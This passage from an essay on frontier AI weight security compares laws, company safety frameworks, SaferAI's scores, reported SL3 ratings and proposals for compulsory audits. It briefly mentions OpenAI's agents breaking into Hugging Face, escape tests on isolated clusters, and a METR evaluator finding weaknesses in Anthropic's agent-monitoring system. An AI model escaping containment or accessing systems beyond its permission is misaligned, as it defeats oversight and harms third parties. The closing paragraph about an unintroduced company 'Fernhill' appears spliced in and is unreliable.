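| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding law, with a voluntary code | Covered, with the infrastructure | No separate security duty | Five days for a serious security breach, under the Code |
| California SB 53 | Law | The framework must describe their protection | No separate security duty | 15 days for a critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | The framework must describe their protection | No separate security duty | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |

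The three rules in the table require developers to tell the public or a regulator something about their tests, but none requires them to keep their test questions or attack prompts secret.

Under California's reporting rule, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy agency could copy the weights and use them quietly without triggering the duty to report. A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights and any malicious change to them. That definition is better because the harm from a theft may come years later, and a warning is most useful before then.

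SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also has the side effect of making specific commitments riskier than vague ones. A company that promises to require two approvals for every export of weights can be fined for an export with one, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

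### What four companies promise

The frameworks of the leading developers differ in what triggers stricter security and in how precisely they name the attacker.

| Company and document | Trigger | Attackers | Measures | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy and August 2026 risk report | Dangerous capability, or inability to rule it out | Crime groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Ten named controls for weights | Sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks are out of scope |
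| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | "High" capability in a tracked category | No fixed level of attacker | Access controls, encryption, outside security audits | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A critical capability level | Set by the recommended security level | The measures for that level | May decide that existing security is adequate |
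| Meta, Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk | Hackers and thieves in general | Access for a small group, protection against theft | At critical risk, protection only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |

Anthropic is the most specific about what it doesn't cover. Its ten controls include egress limits, two-party approval, a list of permitted software, hardware keys, and a requirement that some privileged users log in again every hour. According to rud.is, the public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redaction is reasonable because publishing a list of weak points would help thieves, but it means readers can't judge how well more than half of the controls work.

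Anthropic has also loosened some of its promises. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Just before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

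In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry. In August, Anthropic's weight security was still at the third level of its own scale. The distinction is defensible, because a company that pays for SL4 when its rivals don't may fall behind them. But if safety requires SL4, the recommendation also shows how far Anthropic's own security falls short.

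OpenAI's clause about rivals could weaken security in a similar way. If each company may relax its security when another does, one careless developer can lower the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues make this criticism of several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

Companies' security practices can be stricter than their commitments. In July 2025, Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* reported that OpenAI kept important technology on offline computers, controlled office access with fingerprint scans and blocked outside connections by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, said the company now cuts whole training clusters off from the internet and has its strongest models try to escape from them.

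OpenAI built that boundary mainly to keep models in, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also makes it harder for a thief to send weights out, but a test in which a model tries to escape doesn't cover a bribed employee who copies the weights to a drive. An auditor should ask for separate results for model escape and weight theft.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supplied quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores so that others could check their judgement.

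Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best practice of its peers on every criterion:

Ceiling = Σ wᵢ · max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢ₁₂)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ₁ to sᵢ₁₂ are the 12 companies' scores on it. The weights add up to 1. The result was 54%, so a company could score three times the median by adopting promises that at least one rival has already made.

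| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including security against theft | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap and is probably the easiest to improve, because companies can copy practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

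These scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with strong security but a short framework would score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it replaced two months later.

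The study is more useful for showing whether an auditor would have anything to check. If a company's framework only commits it to "appropriate" action, nobody can prove that the company failed to take it. Stelling and colleagues found such wording used for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often could not tell who had the final say.

### The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

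On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a summary carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that neither had fully reached SL3 and that their security was well below what they needed against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, formerly of the National Security Agency, said that companies could do much more and that governments should require it. Their comments appear in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

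In the replies that Protothema reported, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

The accounts omit who did the assessments, which systems were covered and how the assessors counted partly finished controls. RAND didn't design its levels for certification, and its experts disagreed about what SL3 and above should require. A company described as "just below SL3" could therefore lack a few minor controls or one essential one.

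Anthropic's rating fits what the company has published. SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's August report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the company could hardly claim to meet SL3 in full. Anthropic also said in the report that no frontier developer could yet withstand the most advanced state attacks. There is less public evidence on OpenAI, and its rating depends more on Rosen and the unnamed sources.

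Progress also looks slow. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are right, the two leading companies have moved up about one level in 19 months, while their models have become much more valuable to thieves. The August report also warns that closing off distillation and other easy routes makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

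### Delaying a model to improve security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security campaign that began in April 2026, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

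In November Anthropic went further and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the legislation it proposes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay covers alignment as well as security, that no particular incident caused it, and that the company will extend it if progress is too slow.

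Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, among other steps, has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. When journalists asked about the SL3 rating, a spokesperson pointed to the delay, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

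Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously. It doesn't show how secure the company will be in January. The 18,000 repairs are hard to interpret without knowing how many issues remain, how serious they were and whether any gave a path to the weights. An outside auditor could answer those questions by testing the new clusters before training starts and comparing the results with Anthropic's own criteria.

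### Who should do the checking

A developer's own staff know its systems best and can test them every week, but they work for managers who want to release the next model. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about its flight-control software from the regulator.

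Private auditors are more independent, but they usually depend on the companies that hire them. An auditor known for giving companies failing results may soon have no customers. A regulator can reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

Government inspectors can use knowledge that private firms don't have. A commercial team can imitate a criminal group, but only intelligence agencies know in detail how the most capable states attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stages mock attacks on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, so its inspections test whether the guards can stop intruders as well as whether their paperwork is in order. But the agencies best able to test an AI developer may also want to use its models, and a European company might not want US intelligence agencies examining its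 defences.

The Pentagon used to rely mainly on its suppliers' own word that they followed NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. Its new certification programme, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025, assigns the checking according to how sensitive a supplier's information is. Suppliers at the lowest level assess themselves, outside firms check many of those at the middle level, and government assessors check those at the highest.

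AI developers could divide the work in a similar way. Their own staff would run routine tests on every tier, accredited auditors would check the top tier against SL3 each year, and government teams would test the few companies that claim they can withstand attacks by states. This would also stop a company from claiming SL4 based only on its own judgment.

Amodei proposes a stronger version for new models. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test them, and regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to allow voluntarily. There is some evidence that outsiders find weaknesses. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new ones, according to rud.is.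 But because embedded evaluators have insider access, they need the same vetting and two-person rules as the staff they observe.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory audits is that a developer doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. If someone uses stolen weights for a cyberattack, the victims may never have been the developer's customers, so the company has too little reason to spend money on preventing theft. Voluntary audits also attract the companies with the least to hide. Without an auditor, California can enforce a company's promises only when a breach happens to become public.

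The direct cost of an audit would be small for a frontier developer. Ten auditors at $10,000 each a week would cost $800,000 over eight weeks, although the developer would also have to give them a lot of its engineers' time. This could be a real burden for a small company, so it would make sense to exempt developers whose models are no more dangerous than those anyone can download.

Time is a more serious problem. An eight-week audit takes longer than the 49 days that recently separated one frontier model from the next at a typical leading developer, so auditors who examined every model would always be behind. They should instead examine the enclave, the approval software and the staff procedures once a year, and make a short check when a new model enters service or the developer opens another data centre.

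Secrecy is also a reasonable objection, because an audit produces a list of ways to steal the weights. The full findings belong in the top tier, and auditors should read them on the developer's protected systems. Auditors almost never need a copy of the weights. The public version can name the attackers the auditors imitated and the systems they examined, give the number of serious faults still unfixed after 90 days, and state whether the company refused any request. An auditor who has read the redacted caveats in a risk report can at least tell the public whether those caveats undermine the report's conclusions.

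The case for requiring outside audits is weakest on whether enough people could do them. Few people understand both AI systems and state-level hacking, and the developers can pay them far more than a regulator can. The US government's AI testing centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. A law that required audits before enough auditors existed would encourage auditing firms to sell quick approvals based on checklists.

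That is a reason to introduce the duty in stages. A government could start with the handful of developers whose weights would give a thief capabilities that no downloadable model offers, and require them to meet SL3, which RAND thinks is achievable in six to 12 months. It could also require random transfer tests from the start, because they are cheap and hard to pass with paperwork. Compulsory audits against SL5 would make little sense while parts of it still require hardware that nobody sells.

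Fernhill's managers argued about how much of the audit to publish. The sales team feared that customers would read about three successful transfers and choose a competitor that had published nothing. The auditor suggested waiting until the repairs had passed a second test, which took five weeks. Fernhill then published the number of failures and the dates of the repairs but kept the routes secret. It also told customers that the hired hackers had tested its defences against criminals, but that nobody had yet tested them against a state.
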